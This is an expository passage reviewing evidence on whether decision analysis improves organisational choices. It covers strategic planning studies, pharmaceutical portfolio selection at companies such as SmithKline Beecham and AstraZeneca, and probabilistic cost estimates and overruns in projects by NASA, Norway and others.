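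Decision analysis includes elements of both analysis and process. Lovallo and Sibony counted sensitivity analysis as analysis, but they counted open discussion of the main uncertainties, which a decision tree requires, as process. They also recommend decision trees to make managers consider more outcomes. They found almost no decisions with a very strong process and very poor analysis. Their survey fits the view that a model is of little use unless people discuss it, as board members at the British manufacturer did when they tried out their own figures in the meeting. The survey does not show that discussion would work as well without the model.

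### Strategic planning and performance

Researchers have studied strategic planning far more often than decision analysis. In strategic planning, an organization examines its strengths and surroundings, sets goals and draws up plans to reach them. Both methods rest on the assumption that a systematic procedure works better than intuition, but strategic planning need not involve probabilities.

Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance: A Meta-Analytic Review*, combined 29 samples with 2,496 organizations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance, along with extensive measurement problems. George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 87 correlations from 31 later studies. The average correlation was about 0.23, so planning is associated with roughly 5 percent of the variation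 in performance. The correlation was similar in public and private organizations, and in the United States and elsewhere.

George and his co-authors describe this as a moderate positive impact, but their own breakdown gives reasons for caution. Most of the studies took both the planning and the performance from the same survey, so a respondent with a rosy view of the organization would rate both highly. Studies with more than one source of data found clearly smaller correlations. The results also depended on the measure of performance. Adding up the coefficients of their regression, and converting them back to correlations, gives these predictions for formal planning in private American companies:

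| Measure of performance | One source of data | Several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness in reaching goals | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Financial performance | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Efficiency | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The individual figures are imprecise, and the difference between effectiveness and financial performance is not statistically significant. But the predicted correlation for financial performance with independent data, the case closest to the capital budgeting hypothesis, is only 0.11, which explains about 1 percent of the variation. Even that may be too high, because George and colleagues included only journal articles, and one of two tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, was strongly significant.

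Capon and colleagues avoided some of these weaknesses by using their raters' classification instead of the companies' own claims. From 1977 to 1981, companies with corporate strategic plans earned an average of 12.0 percent on capital. Those with strategic plans only in their divisions earned 11.2 percent, and those whose plans were mainly budgets earned 10.5 percent at the corporate level and 9.2 percent at the division level. Adjusting for size, industry, diversification and product maturity made little difference. Seven companies that did no long-term planning earned the most, at 13.2 percent, but their average was 10.4 percent without one outstanding performer.

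By 1991, about 69 percent of the strategic planners were still independent, compared with 43 percent of the companies that planned mainly through budgets and two of the seven that did not plan. Capon and colleagues treat survival as a sign of success. It often is for managers, but shareholders can gain more from a takeover than they would have if the company had stayed independent.

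## Choosing drug projects with portfolio decision analysis

A positive net present value (NPV) means that a project is worth its cost, but a company with more worthwhile projects than it can fund still has to leave some out. Drug companies face this problem constantly. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) spent over $6bn on research and development in 2010 and had 147 projects in 13 areas of medicine, according to *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2014). Portfolio decision analysis uses decision analysis to divide a limited budget among many projects. Some drug companies have long used decision analysis. Bayer's pharmaceutical business began in the late 1980s, according to *How Bayer Makes Decisions to Develop New Drugs*. The industry is also well suited to research on whether decision analysis improves decisions, because public registers record which drugs entered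 trials and which ones regulators approved.

### Valuing one drug

A new drug normally passes through three phases of trials on people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients before regulators review the results. To value a drug, an analyst needs the cost of each stage, the chance of passing each one, and the drug's value if regulators approve it. Estimates of that value usually start from a forecast of peak sales, the drug's revenue in its best year.

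*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 9,704 development programs from 2011 to 2020. The analysis found success rates of 52.0 percent for Phase I, 28.9 percent for Phase II, 57.8 percent for Phase III and 90.6 percent for the final review. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I a 7.9 percent chance of approval.

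A drug that has already passed Phase I has a 15.1 percent chance. Say that its Phase II trial costs £40m, Phase III costs £150m, and the drug would be worth £1,500m if approved, all in present values. The company pays for Phase III only if Phase II succeeds, so

expected NPV = 0.1513 × £1,500m − 0.289 × £150m − £40m = £144m

### Ranking by value per pound

It seems natural to fund the projects with the highest expected NPV first, but this favours big projects over efficient ones. Here are three projects competing for a budget of £100m:

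| Project | Cost | Expected NPV | Expected NPV per £1 of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100m | £150m | £1.50 |
| B | £60m | £120m | £2.00 |
| C | £40m | £90m | £2.25 |

If a company ranks projects by expected NPV alone, it spends its whole budget on A. If it ranks them by expected NPV per pound, it funds C and then B, and the same budget yields an expected NPV of £210m, which is £60m more. The projects and forecasts are the same in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from the order of funding.

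The rule can fail when projects are large compared with the budget. If B cost £70m and had an expected NPV of £140m, the company would fund C first and then could not afford A or B. Its expected NPV would be £90m, less than from A alone. With only a few large projects, the analyst should compare every affordable combination.

### SmithKline Beecham's $2.6 billion

The best-known case comes from SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, and was described by Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1998. According to a summary of their article on the research-management site R&D Today, strong-willed project leaders had been competing for money for projects that only they fully understood. One manager implied that people were manipulating the numbers ("Figures can't lie, but liars can figure").

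Under the new process, each team had to propose four versions of its project. One continued the existing plan, one asked for more money to widen or speed up the work, one did less, and one closed the project while keeping as much as possible of what the team had learned. Analysts then valued the projects with decision trees, consulting people inside and outside each team, and a selection panel debated the values until everyone was content. Finally, an internal consulting group independent of the projects put together a portfolio for the panel to review.

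The four versions show how much value each increase in a project's budget would add, which an all-or-nothing proposal hides. If a £30m version of project B could get £100m of the £120m value of the full £60m version, the other £30m would add only £20m, and the company might do better to spend it elsewhere. HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, a lecture on the case, gives the hypothetical example of a project leader who complains that a cut will lose the company $10m. The managers can reply that the same money will bring in $15m on another project.

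*Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (Menke, 2013) reports that the expected value of the portfolio rose by $2.6bn, for an effort that cost several million dollars. R&D Today describes the gain as a projected threefold improvement in return on assets. Both figures are forecasts. Menke, a consultant who helped develop the approach at SDG, acknowledges this and thinks it almost impossible to attribute realized value to portfolio management, because that value also depends on the people who later make and sell the product. The optimizer's curse probably inflated the projected gain, since the company was choosing among several versions of every project. But the arithmetic used to rank the projects is sound, and part of the gain was probably real.

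The later record is weak evidence of whether the process worked. Jean-Pierre Garnier, GSK's first chief executive, acknowledged that the two companies that merged to form GSK had both been stumbling in drug development, according to a press report quoted in Isegoria's *Bureaucracy Buster* (2006). But the merger came only two years after Sharpe and Keelin's article, too soon for the process to have affected approvals much, since a drug takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval. Between 2006 and 2022, regulators approved 17 of the 187 GSK drugs that Schuhmacher and colleagues counted, or 9.1 percent, the third-lowest rate among 18 large companies. By then, however, GSK had reorganized its research more than once, and the approval rate doesn't show how much of the old process survived.

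Menke also reports that the share prices of drug companies with the best portfolio practices outperformed both the stock market and an index of their industry, and he calls the association strong. Like Macmillan's study of oil companies, his comparison leaves cause and effect unclear. The result also depends on who decides which companies have the best practices, and when.

### Is it the ranking or the estimates?

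A company can't fund the same pipeline both with and without portfolio decision analysis, but a simulation can compare the two. In simulations published in 2004, Jeffrey Keisler compared several ways of choosing projects with a baseline of random funding. Some simulated companies ranked projects by expected NPV per unit of cost using rough estimates, while others first used decision analysis to improve the estimates. Ranking often added more value than improving the estimates did, even though improving the estimates cost more. Shortcuts such as analysing only certain projects helped, but not reliably.

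A simplified case shows why. Let all projects cost the same, let their true values and the estimates be normally distributed, and let the company fund the better-looking half of a large pipeline. Compared with random funding,

average gain per funded project = 0.8 × r × σ

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the projects' true values and *r* is the correlation between estimated and true values. If *σ* is £100m and rough estimates have a correlation of 0.6, ranking by them gains £48m per project. Raising the correlation to 0.8 through careful analysis adds only another £16m.

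The comparison with random funding overstates the benefit of ranking, because managers who choose by instinct and argument do better than chance. If their informal order of preference has a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, they already gain £40m per project. Ranking by the rough estimates then adds £8m, while the careful analysis still adds £16m. Keisler's result shows that ranking projects by rough estimates can add more value than careful analysis, but a company would have to know how well it already chooses before applying the result to itself.

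The benefit of ranking projects also depends on the budget. *Components of Portfolio Value of Information* separates the benefit of ranking projects correctly from the benefit of excluding bad ones, and identifies when ranking matters most. A company that can afford nearly all its projects gains little from ranking them, but can still gain from dropping those that would lose money.

In *The value of assessing weights in multi-criteria portfolio decision analysis*, Keisler (2008) extended the simulations to projects with several aims. He tested simple rules, such as weighting every aim equally or using the weights of one randomly chosen stakeholder, to find out when assessing the weights properly is worthwhile.

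### Forecasts of peak sales

The value of an approved drug is usually the largest number in the calculation, and forecasters are bad at estimating it. Cha, Rifai and Sarraf (2013), in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, examined 1,700 analysts' forecasts for 260 drugs launched from 2002 to 2011. More than 60 percent of the forecasts were off by more than 40 percent, and a sizable number were more than 160 percent too high, according to Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts*. Tataru reports in *Commercial Pharma Forecasts Are Surprisingly Inaccurate* (2020) that peak sales differed by 71 percent from forecasts made a year before launch, and by 45 percent from those made six years after it.

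The median forecast was within 4 percent of actual peak sales, according to a passage of the study quoted in *Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version*, so the forecasts were not biased overall. This problem differs from the one with Norwegian oil fields, where forecasts were mostly too high, and a company could not solve it by cutting every sales forecast by the same percentage.

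A commenter on *Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version* objected that the forecasts came from Wall Street analysts, and asked to see the companies' own. The objection is fair because a company knows more about its drug than outsiders do, but its forecasters may also want the project to survive. A company deciding on a Phase II trial also has to forecast sales many years before launch, so its errors could easily be larger than those in the study.

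If the value of the approved drug is proportional to its sales, the project's expected NPV of £144m would fall to £53m with peak sales 40 percent below forecast and rise to £234m with sales 40 percent above it. The company should run the Phase II trial in either case, because sales would have to fall 63 percent short before the project lost money on average. However, the drug's place in a ranking could change completely. Errors of this size do less harm when a company is deciding whether to fund a promising drug at all than when it is choosing among several, which is the purpose of portfolio analysis.

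Selecting projects by their forecasts makes the errors worse among those ranked highest. EvaluatePharma's *Blockbuster Expectations Don't Always Translate to Market Reality* (2013) reviewed five years of forecasts and found that the products expected to sell best often disappointed, while others far exceeded low expectations.

Published estimates of the industry's returns have the same problem. Deloitte's *Measuring return from pharmaceutical innovation 2025* (2025) uses forecast revenues for drugs in late-stage development, so a company may score well because it chose good drugs or only because its forecasters were optimistic.

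### Probabilities of success

Most companies can start from historical success rates, but these vary with the sample and the method. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) cites a review of eight papers that reported overall success rates from 8.3 to 13.4 percent. An average rate is objective, but someone has to adjust it because it doesn't account for the particular molecule or its earlier trials.

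GSK for a time used the wrong number altogether. It treated the statistical power of a trial, typically 90 percent in Phase III, as the probability of success, as *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* recounts. But power is the chance of a positive result if the drug works as well as the designers assume. If there is a 60 percent chance that it does and a 40 percent chance that it does nothing, a trial with 90 percent power and a 2.5 percent chance of a false positive succeeds only 55 percent of the time:

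0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.55

GSK staff noticed that Phase III trials across the industry succeeded less than 90 percent of the time. The company now routinely asks experts for a distribution of a drug's possible effects and averages over it to estimate a trial's chance of success. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* describes GSK's experience with this procedure. The procedure is more logical than using power as the estimate, but whether its estimates are well calibrated depends on the experts.

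Scientists who run clinical trials tend to overestimate their chances of success. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the leaders of newly registered trials for the probability of a positive main result. Among the 104 trials with results, the average forecast was 59.6 percent, but 43.3 percent succeeded. The average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, was 0.25, the same as if the investigators had answered 50 percent every time.

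They were better at telling which trials would succeed. A successful trial had about a 76 percent chance of having received a higher forecast than a failed one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is encouraging for portfolio decisions, because a company can correct forecasts that are too high on average, but it can't use forecasts to rank projects if they don't distinguish likely successes from likely failures. However, most of these trials had no commercial sponsor, and only 17 percent of invited investigators took part, so drug companies' own estimates could be better or worse.

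A company can check the accuracy of its probability estimates by comparing past estimates with outcomes. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) describes the company's evaluation of 26 years of its own estimates.

Statistical models can also supply probabilities. In *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2026), a model that used only what was known about each product at the start of development gave an average probability of 44 percent to drugs that regulators later approved and 17 percent to those that companies abandoned. The gap is large, but the model covered only products that had already been approved or abandoned. The 2025 work on language processing is also meant to improve predictions of trial success. Neither result by itself shows that a company would choose a better portfolio. To test this, a researcher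 would need to record which drugs managers planned to fund, show them the predictions, and compare the drugs they then added with the ones they dropped.

### AstraZeneca's fivefold improvement

AstraZeneca reported that 4 percent of its projects got from the nomination of a candidate drug to the end of Phase III between 2005 and 2010, compared with 19 percent between 2012 and 2016. The company attributed the rise partly to its "5R" framework, which it had made a central part of a new research strategy in 2011.

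The five Rs are the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patient and the right commercial potential. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the review from which AstraZeneca derived them, which covered its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. Reviewing failures along with successes is better than studying only successes. Timmerman Report's *What If You Can't Pick Winners in R&D* (2024) warns that traits shared by successful projects have little predictive value unless someone checks whether the failures shared them.

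When AstraZeneca introduced the framework, it also revised how it validated targets, refined molecules, modelled doses and tested for safety, and it tried to build a culture in which scientists would report bad news. The mix of drugs may have changed too, and success rates differ between diseases and types of drug. Few candidates nominated after 2011 could have finished Phase III by 2016, so many of the late-stage successes probably came from drugs the company had picked under the old system.

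Luck may also have exaggerated the improvement. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* compares drug research to a lottery in which companies' results tend to revert to the industry average. If 18 companies each develop 50 drugs, and every drug has a 10 percent chance of success, about two companies will have a success rate of 4 percent or less by chance alone. Those two are the most likely to overhaul their research, and will probably do better afterwards whatever they change. But on these assumptions they would return to only about 10 percent, so chance would not explain all of a rise to 19 percent.

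Over a longer period, AstraZeneca's success rate looks about average. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that 17 of its 129 drugs (13.2 percent) won approval between 2006 and 2022, compared with 13.1 percent for all 18 companies combined. This does not contradict the company's figures, because the study includes the bad years before 2011 and measures success from Phase I. But it also does not suggest that AstraZeneca overtook its competitors by much. AstraZeneca employees wrote the account of the improvement, and companies whose success rates fall have less reason to publish. Pfizer and Lilly are among the others that have reported gains, according to IQVIA's *A New Look at R&D Productivity*.

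The 5R framework is only partly decision analysis. According to Cytel, which promotes software for such decisions, AstraZeneca uses a quantitative approach to decide whether to continue or stop a project, from preclinical work to the end of Phase II. Setting numerical rules in advance fits decision analysis well. But the five Rs are mainly a checklist of scientific and commercial questions about one drug, and a team can answer them all without comparing the drug's expected value with that of other uses of the money. If the framework caused the improvement, better biology and a willingness to stop projects earlier contributed at least as much as decision analysis did.

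A higher success rate does not necessarily mean a better portfolio, either. If a company swaps a drug with a 10 percent chance of earning £3bn for one with a 30 percent chance of earning £500m, its success rate triples but its expected revenue halves, from £300m to £150m. AbbVie had the lowest approval rate of the 18 companies, 8.1 percent, but it also had Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug whose total sales reached nearly $200bn by 2023.

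## Probabilistic cost and schedule estimates and project overruns

After choosing a project, a company or government has to decide how much money and time to allow for it. Many now forecast both with Monte Carlo simulation, which became available as a spreadsheet add-on in the 1980s. Researchers can check these forecasts more easily than most because every finished project has a final cost and a completion date.

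### From ranges to a budget

An estimator starts with a base estimate, which leaves out anything that might go wrong. Experts then give a low, a most likely and a high figure for each item, such as earthworks or concrete. They also list possible events, such as a late delivery, with a probability and a cost for each. A simulation combines all of these into a probability distribution for the total cost. Managers choose a percentile of that distribution as the budget, and the contingency is the budget minus the base estimate.

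*Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example of a program with a base estimate of $825,000 but only about a 40 percent chance of costing that much or less. A manager who wants a 50 percent chance of staying within budget (the P50) adds a contingency of $83,000 to the base estimate, while one who wants a 70 percent chance adds $271,000.

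Many companies skip the simulation, multiply the cost of each possible event by its probability, and add up the results. If ten independent events each have a 20 percent chance of costing £5m, this gives a contingency of £10m. But there is a 32 percent chance that three or more of the events will happen, so a company that wants at least an 80 percent chance of having enough needs £15m. *Project Risk Costs* compared the two methods on lists of risks from 271 real projects and found that the simulated cost of the risks could be up to three times the simple sum. It did not compare either method's estimates with what the projects finally cost.

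### Twenty items that rise together

The width of the simulated distribution depends heavily on whether the items tend to go over budget together. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A* (2023), which covers road and rail projects that seek federal money, gives a formula for the simplest case. If *n* items each have a standard deviation of *σ*, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, then

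standard deviation of the total = σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Take a project with 20 items that cost £5m each on average, with a standard deviation of £1.5m. The average total is £100m whatever the correlation. If the total is roughly normally distributed, the budgets are as follows:

| Correlation between items | Standard deviation of total | P80 budget | P90 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | £6.7m | £105.6m | £108.6m |
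| 0.3 | £17.4m | £114.6m | £122.2m |
| 1 | £30.0m | £125.2m | £138.4m |

Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 but the analyst treats the items as independent. The analyst will recommend £105.6m as a P80 budget, when the real chance of staying within it is 63 percent. The analyst will also put the chance of a cost above £120m at 1 in 700, but it is really about 1 in 8.

Costs usually rise together because the items share a labour market, a management team and a site. A simulation that draws each item's cost independently can produce impossible combinations. In one of the Australian examples, a 450 mm concrete pipe comes out more expensive than a 600 mm pipe of the same kind.

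Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards point out in *Incorporating Psychological Influences in Probabilistic Cost Analysis* that an analyst who ignores correlation could shrink the uncertainty at will by dividing the estimate into smaller items. Splitting each of the 20 items into four, with the same percentage range for each part, would halve the standard deviation of the total to £3.4m without adding any information about the project.

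Estimating 190 separate correlations is impractical, so the Commonwealth of Australia prefers models that simulate the causes of cost changes. If low labour productivity is one of the uncertainties, a simulation run that draws low productivity raises the cost of every item that uses labour, so those costs are correlated without anyone having to estimate the correlations. Analysts who keep the item-by-item method can at least run it once with no correlation and once with full correlation. In a worked example for a project of about $1bn, the two runs differ by $124m at the P90.

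The usual simulation also assumes that managers will hand back savings on one item to pay for overruns on another. Kujawski and colleagues think this is unrealistic, and cite the rule that "Money Allocated Is Money Spent". If the 20 managers each receive £5m and spend all of it even when the work could cost less, the project will cost £112m on average instead of £100m, whether or not the items' costs are correlated.

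### Work that nobody has listed

Even a model with the right correlations covers only the work that someone has listed. Suppose the project above has a P80 budget of £114.6m, and the engineers then discover that the site needs £15m of drainage. This raises the average cost to £115m, so the budget has slightly less than an even chance of being enough, even if the ranges for the original 20 items were all accurate.

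To widen their ranges to allow for missing work, the experts would have to judge separately how much an unfinished design will add to the cost of concrete, steel, pipes and every other item. Hollmann argues in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* that teams can't do this. He recommends using a regression equation, fitted to past projects, that predicts the contingency from ratings of how complete the design is, how complex the plant is and how biased the base estimate seems. The team then adds the risks specific to the project, such as bad ground.

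AACE International, the cost engineers' association, has narrowed its advice accordingly. Its *NEW RP* (2022) recommends simulation using ranges for the items in an estimate only when a project has well-defined scope, no new technology and minimal complexity. Large, novel projects, which have the most to gain from a good contingency estimate, do not meet these conditions.

### The evidence from Independent Project Analysis

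The consulting firm Independent Project Analysis (IPA) has records of thousands of completed industrial projects, mostly from companies that pay it to compare their projects with competitors'. In a 2004 conference paper, two of its analysts, Scott Burroughs and Gob Juntima, used such records to compare four ways of setting contingency: fixed percentages, expert judgment, simulation and regression. They found that contingencies had been getting further from the amounts projects needed, even though more companies were using sophisticated methods. Simulation did particularly badly when a project's scope was poorly defined.

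Hollmann cites IPA research in which item-by-item simulation produced a contingency of about 9 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points, regardless of a project's actual risks. His figures suggest that this is far too little for large chemical plants and refineries, which needed about 31 percent for an even chance of staying within budget. Small projects at existing plants tended to cost less than their budgets because their managers padded the estimates to avoid asking for more money.

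Simulation has since become the normal method for large projects. Munshi reports in *Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis* that companies used it to set the cost contingency for about 60 percent of the projects above $20m that they approved over a decade, and analysed schedule risk for 57 percent. Most companies expected their final estimates to be accurate to within 10 percent, but the range that covered 80 percent of projects ran from 17 percent under the estimate to 42 percent over it, even after contingency.

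Munshi's most damaging result is that projects with poorly defined scope did not have larger contingencies, even though they needed them because their overruns were much larger. At every level of scope definition, projects that used simulation set aside about as much as those that did not. The simulations did not capture the main source of the overruns.

Both writers have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Munshi's article introduces an IPA product that estimates contingency from the firm's database, and Hollmann is a consultant who promotes a similar approach. IPA also does its own rating of how well each project is defined. But the theory predicts this result, and a simulation that doesn't account for missing work should produce similar estimates for a finished design and a sketch. The evidence is against simulation as companies commonly practise it. Munshi says that most projects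 use invented distributions and treat them as independent, so his comparison can't show how well a simulation with realistic inputs would do.

### A favourable test in Sydney

The best results for simulation come from Napier and Liu (2008), in *The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating*. They studied 11 water projects in the Sydney region, with costs from $4m to $120m. One team had estimated all of them by holding workshops with engineers, clients and other specialists and simulating the risks they identified. Napier and Liu report that 10 of the 11 final costs fell between the P10 and the P90, but their tables give ranges for only ten projects, nine of which finished inside. Well-calibrated ranges would be expected to contain eight in ten final costs, so this is still a good result, and much better than the record of Norway's oil production forecasts.

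However, Napier and Liu excluded projects with many significant scope changes. They also subtracted from the final costs any extra spending that came from risks outside the model. Both steps make sense for testing how well the team estimated the cost of the risks it knew about, but they remove the errors that IPA considers most important.

The budgets may also have influenced the costs. Six of the projects were alliances, in which the client and contractors share the benefit of keeping to an agreed target. Four of those six finished within 1 percent of the target. Forecasts of construction costs are seldom that precise, so the partners probably adjusted their work to fit the money available. That is good cost control, but it makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

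### NASA's 70 percent rule

Since 2009, NASA's policy has been to budget major projects at a 70 percent joint confidence level, which means a 70 percent chance of finishing both within the budget and by the promised date. This is stricter than setting a P70 budget and a P70 schedule separately. If cost and schedule were independent, a project with a 70 percent chance of meeting each would have only a 49 percent chance of meeting both. In practice, late projects also tend to go over budget because they keep paying their staff, so the joint chance is between 49 and 70 percent.

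The rule did not end large overruns. The Government Accountability Office, which audits NASA's major projects every year, reported in 2020 that the costs of projects in development had grown by about 31 percent on average, after several years of worsening results. In its 2024 audit, the combined overrun of current projects was $4.4bn, down from $7.6bn a year earlier. These totals are a poor guide to whether estimates are improving, because a project's overrun drops out of the total once the project is finished.

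The totals are also a poor test of the rule itself, because a few huge projects dominate them and some of those began before the rule took full effect. A fairer test would measure what share of projects met both their budget and their date, which should be about 70 percent, and how badly the others missed. NASA committed, at 70 percent confidence, to flying its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, by November 2018, and the rocket first flew in November 2022. One missed date is no evidence against a 70 percent forecast, but a four-year delay on a schedule of only about four years suggests that the forecast gave too little probability to long delays.

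### Norway's outside reviewers

Since 2000, Norway's Ministry of Finance has required private consultants to review the cost estimates for large state projects before parliament approves the money. The requirement at first covered projects above 500 million kroner. The consultants do their own uncertainty analysis and recommend two figures. Parliament normally approves a budget close to the P85, but the agency running the project gets a target close to the P50, and the ministry above it controls the difference. This arrangement is meant to address the problem that managers spend whatever they have.

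About 80 percent of the reviewed projects have finished within the approved budget, according to the Concept research programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, which the finance ministry funds to study the scheme. That is close to the 85 percent that good calibration would imply, and far better than the record of IPA's industrial projects or NASA's spacecraft.

It is harder to say how much of this success is due to the reviews. A 2015 paper by James Odeck, Morten Welde and Gro Holst Volden compared Norwegian road projects from before and after the scheme began, and found smaller overruns afterwards. But the road agency was also improving its own methods over the same period, and overruns on Norwegian roads had never been especially large. An earlier study by Odeck of 610 road projects found an average overrun of 7.9 percent, according to *The accuracy of hybrid estimating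 approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010). The average in a well-known international sample was 20 percent.

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed projects from the same period would control for that trend, but not for project size. The reviewed projects are all large, and Odeck's earlier study found that small road projects had larger percentage overruns than large ones. It would be fairer to compare projects just above the cost threshold with those just below it.

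A P85 budget is also easier to keep than a P50 one. If a country raised its budgets from the P50 to the P85 and changed nothing else, the share of projects with overruns would fall from 50 to 15 percent, but every project would cost the same as before. The P50 targets are therefore the better test of the estimates. Concept's researchers have found final costs both above and below these targets, without the large one-sided errors common elsewhere.

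### Reference class forecasting against simulation

Reference class forecasting sets a project's contingency from the overruns of similar past projects, so it allows for whatever those projects left out of their estimates, even if that was something as basic as drainage. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, reports that Britain was the first European government to require the method for state-sponsored transport projects and that Denmark soon followed.

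Most of the direct tests in that review favour reference classes over simulation. Batselier and Vanhoucke compared the two on a single construction project and then on 23, and the reference class gave more accurate forecasts of final cost, provided the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Park reached the same conclusion for transport projects in Britain and the United States. But a study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found little reason to switch to reference classes, because the existing estimates were already fairly accurate. In Saudi Arabia, a model based on a survey of project managers about particular risks beat the reference class.

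The most accurate forecasting method seems to depend on when planners make the forecast. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that, for 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts before the design work, while regression and a related method did better once a detailed design existed. This fits the argument about scope, since planners have less missing work to allow for at the later stage.

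Liu and colleagues got a different result when they compared three groups of Australian projects:

| Method | Projects | Average difference from estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges based on past projects | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5 points |
| Conventional fixed percentage | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 points |
| Workshop and simulation | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0 points |

Differences between the three groups of projects could easily account for simulation having the best figures here. The 11 simulation projects are the Sydney water projects again, with the same exclusions and adjustments. The projects with ranges based on past results were all roads built by one state authority, and the conventional group came from a survey in which project managers reported their own results from memory.

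Liu and colleagues count the roads as a success for the use of past data because the roads tended to finish under budget. But an estimate that is 10 percent too high is less accurate than one that is 4 percent too low. Overestimating also ties up money the authority could have spent on other roads.

A planner doesn't have to choose between the two methods. Suppose that similar past projects suggest a cost of £130m, with a standard deviation of £30m, and a simulation suggests £110m, with a standard deviation of £15m. If both forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance:

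combined forecast = 0.2 × £130m + 0.8 × £110m = £114m

Bordley found in simulated cases that a combination of this kind had smaller errors than either forecast alone. But the weights depend on the standard deviations, so if the simulation's standard deviation is understated, the combined forecast will be too close to the simulation's. For example, if the simulation's true standard deviation is also £30m, the two forecasts should have equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of £120m.

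Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam showed with 52 projects that narrower reference classes are more relevant but leave fewer cases to estimate from. A planner who wants a low estimate can also look for a class that produces one.

### Bias, lowballing or changes of scope?

Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford researcher who did most to promote reference class forecasting, attributes overruns to two kinds of bias, honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately quote a low cost to get a project approved. He and his colleagues found that 86 percent of 258 transport projects had cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. They also found that estimates had not improved over 70 years. They argue that if the errors were ordinary mistakes, about as many projects would come in under their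 estimates as over, and estimators would have learned from them.

Both parts of this argument have gaps. Ordinary mistakes can be lopsided too, because costs have more room to rise than to fall. The Australian guidance gives the 450 mm pipe a price between $350 and $425, with $370 the most likely. The average of that triangular distribution is about $382, so an estimator who honestly adds up the most likely prices will be 3 percent too low. This can't explain an average overrun of 45 percent, but it shows that lopsided errors alone don't prove bias. Estimators also can't learn from past projects if they never see the cost records, and Napier and Liu note that contractors keep their records from competitors and that public clients have political reasons to hide theirs.

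Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and other critics attribute overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting. They point out that some estimators are too pessimistic, and that many people contribute to the estimate on large projects, so individual biases may partly cancel. In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question unsettled. Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg, while co-author Jeffrey Pinto joined Ika and Love in 2022 in arguing that bias and error both contribute to overruns.

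Some of the disagreement is about which estimate to start from. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the estimate at the time of the decision to build, while several of his critics measure them from the award of the construction contract. If a railway is estimated at £100m when ministers approve it and £125m when the contractor signs, and finally costs £130m, the overrun is 30 percent by the first measure and 4 percent by the second. The later estimate is the right one for judging the contractor, but ministers used the earlier one when they decided to build.

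An overrun attributed to a change of scope can still be the result of a biased estimate. Suppose a station is added to a railway after work has begun. If a town asked for it only then, the estimate may have been sound for the original railway. But if the planners knew all along that the railway needed the station and left it out to keep the price down, the estimate was deliberately low. Records that give "scope change" as the cause of an overrun don't distinguish between these cases.

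The right remedy depends on the cause of the overruns. Past data can correct honest optimism, but dishonest promoters may respond to a standard uplift by lowering their base estimates further, so they need independent review or a penalty. If the problem is unfinished design, the remedy is more engineering before approval. Hollmann criticizes Flyvbjerg's method for accepting the historical overrun as normal when companies could reduce it by defining projects better. But an organization can improve its designs and still use its recent record to set the contingency.

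### Accurate budgets and better choices

A government can forecast a bridge's cost perfectly and still build one that is useless. Even a correction to cost estimates that is right on average can lead it to choose worse projects.

Suppose a government is considering two dams, each with an estimated cost of £100m. The first would bring benefits worth £150m and the second £180m. Past dams have overrun by 60 percent on average, so the government raises both estimates to £160m, rejects the first dam and builds the second. But the first would have cost £120m, and the second costs £200m. The corrected estimates were right on average, yet the government lost £20m on the dam it built and missed a £30m gain on the one it rejected. Without the correction, it would have built both and gained £10m overall.

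Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan applied reference class forecasting to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank between 1975 and 2015. The method screened out some dams that cost more than they were worth, but it also rejected others with a positive net present value. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, it did not improve the projects' overall economic performance. Data on all dams can help estimate how much dams overrun in general, but predicting which ones will overrun most requires information about each site.

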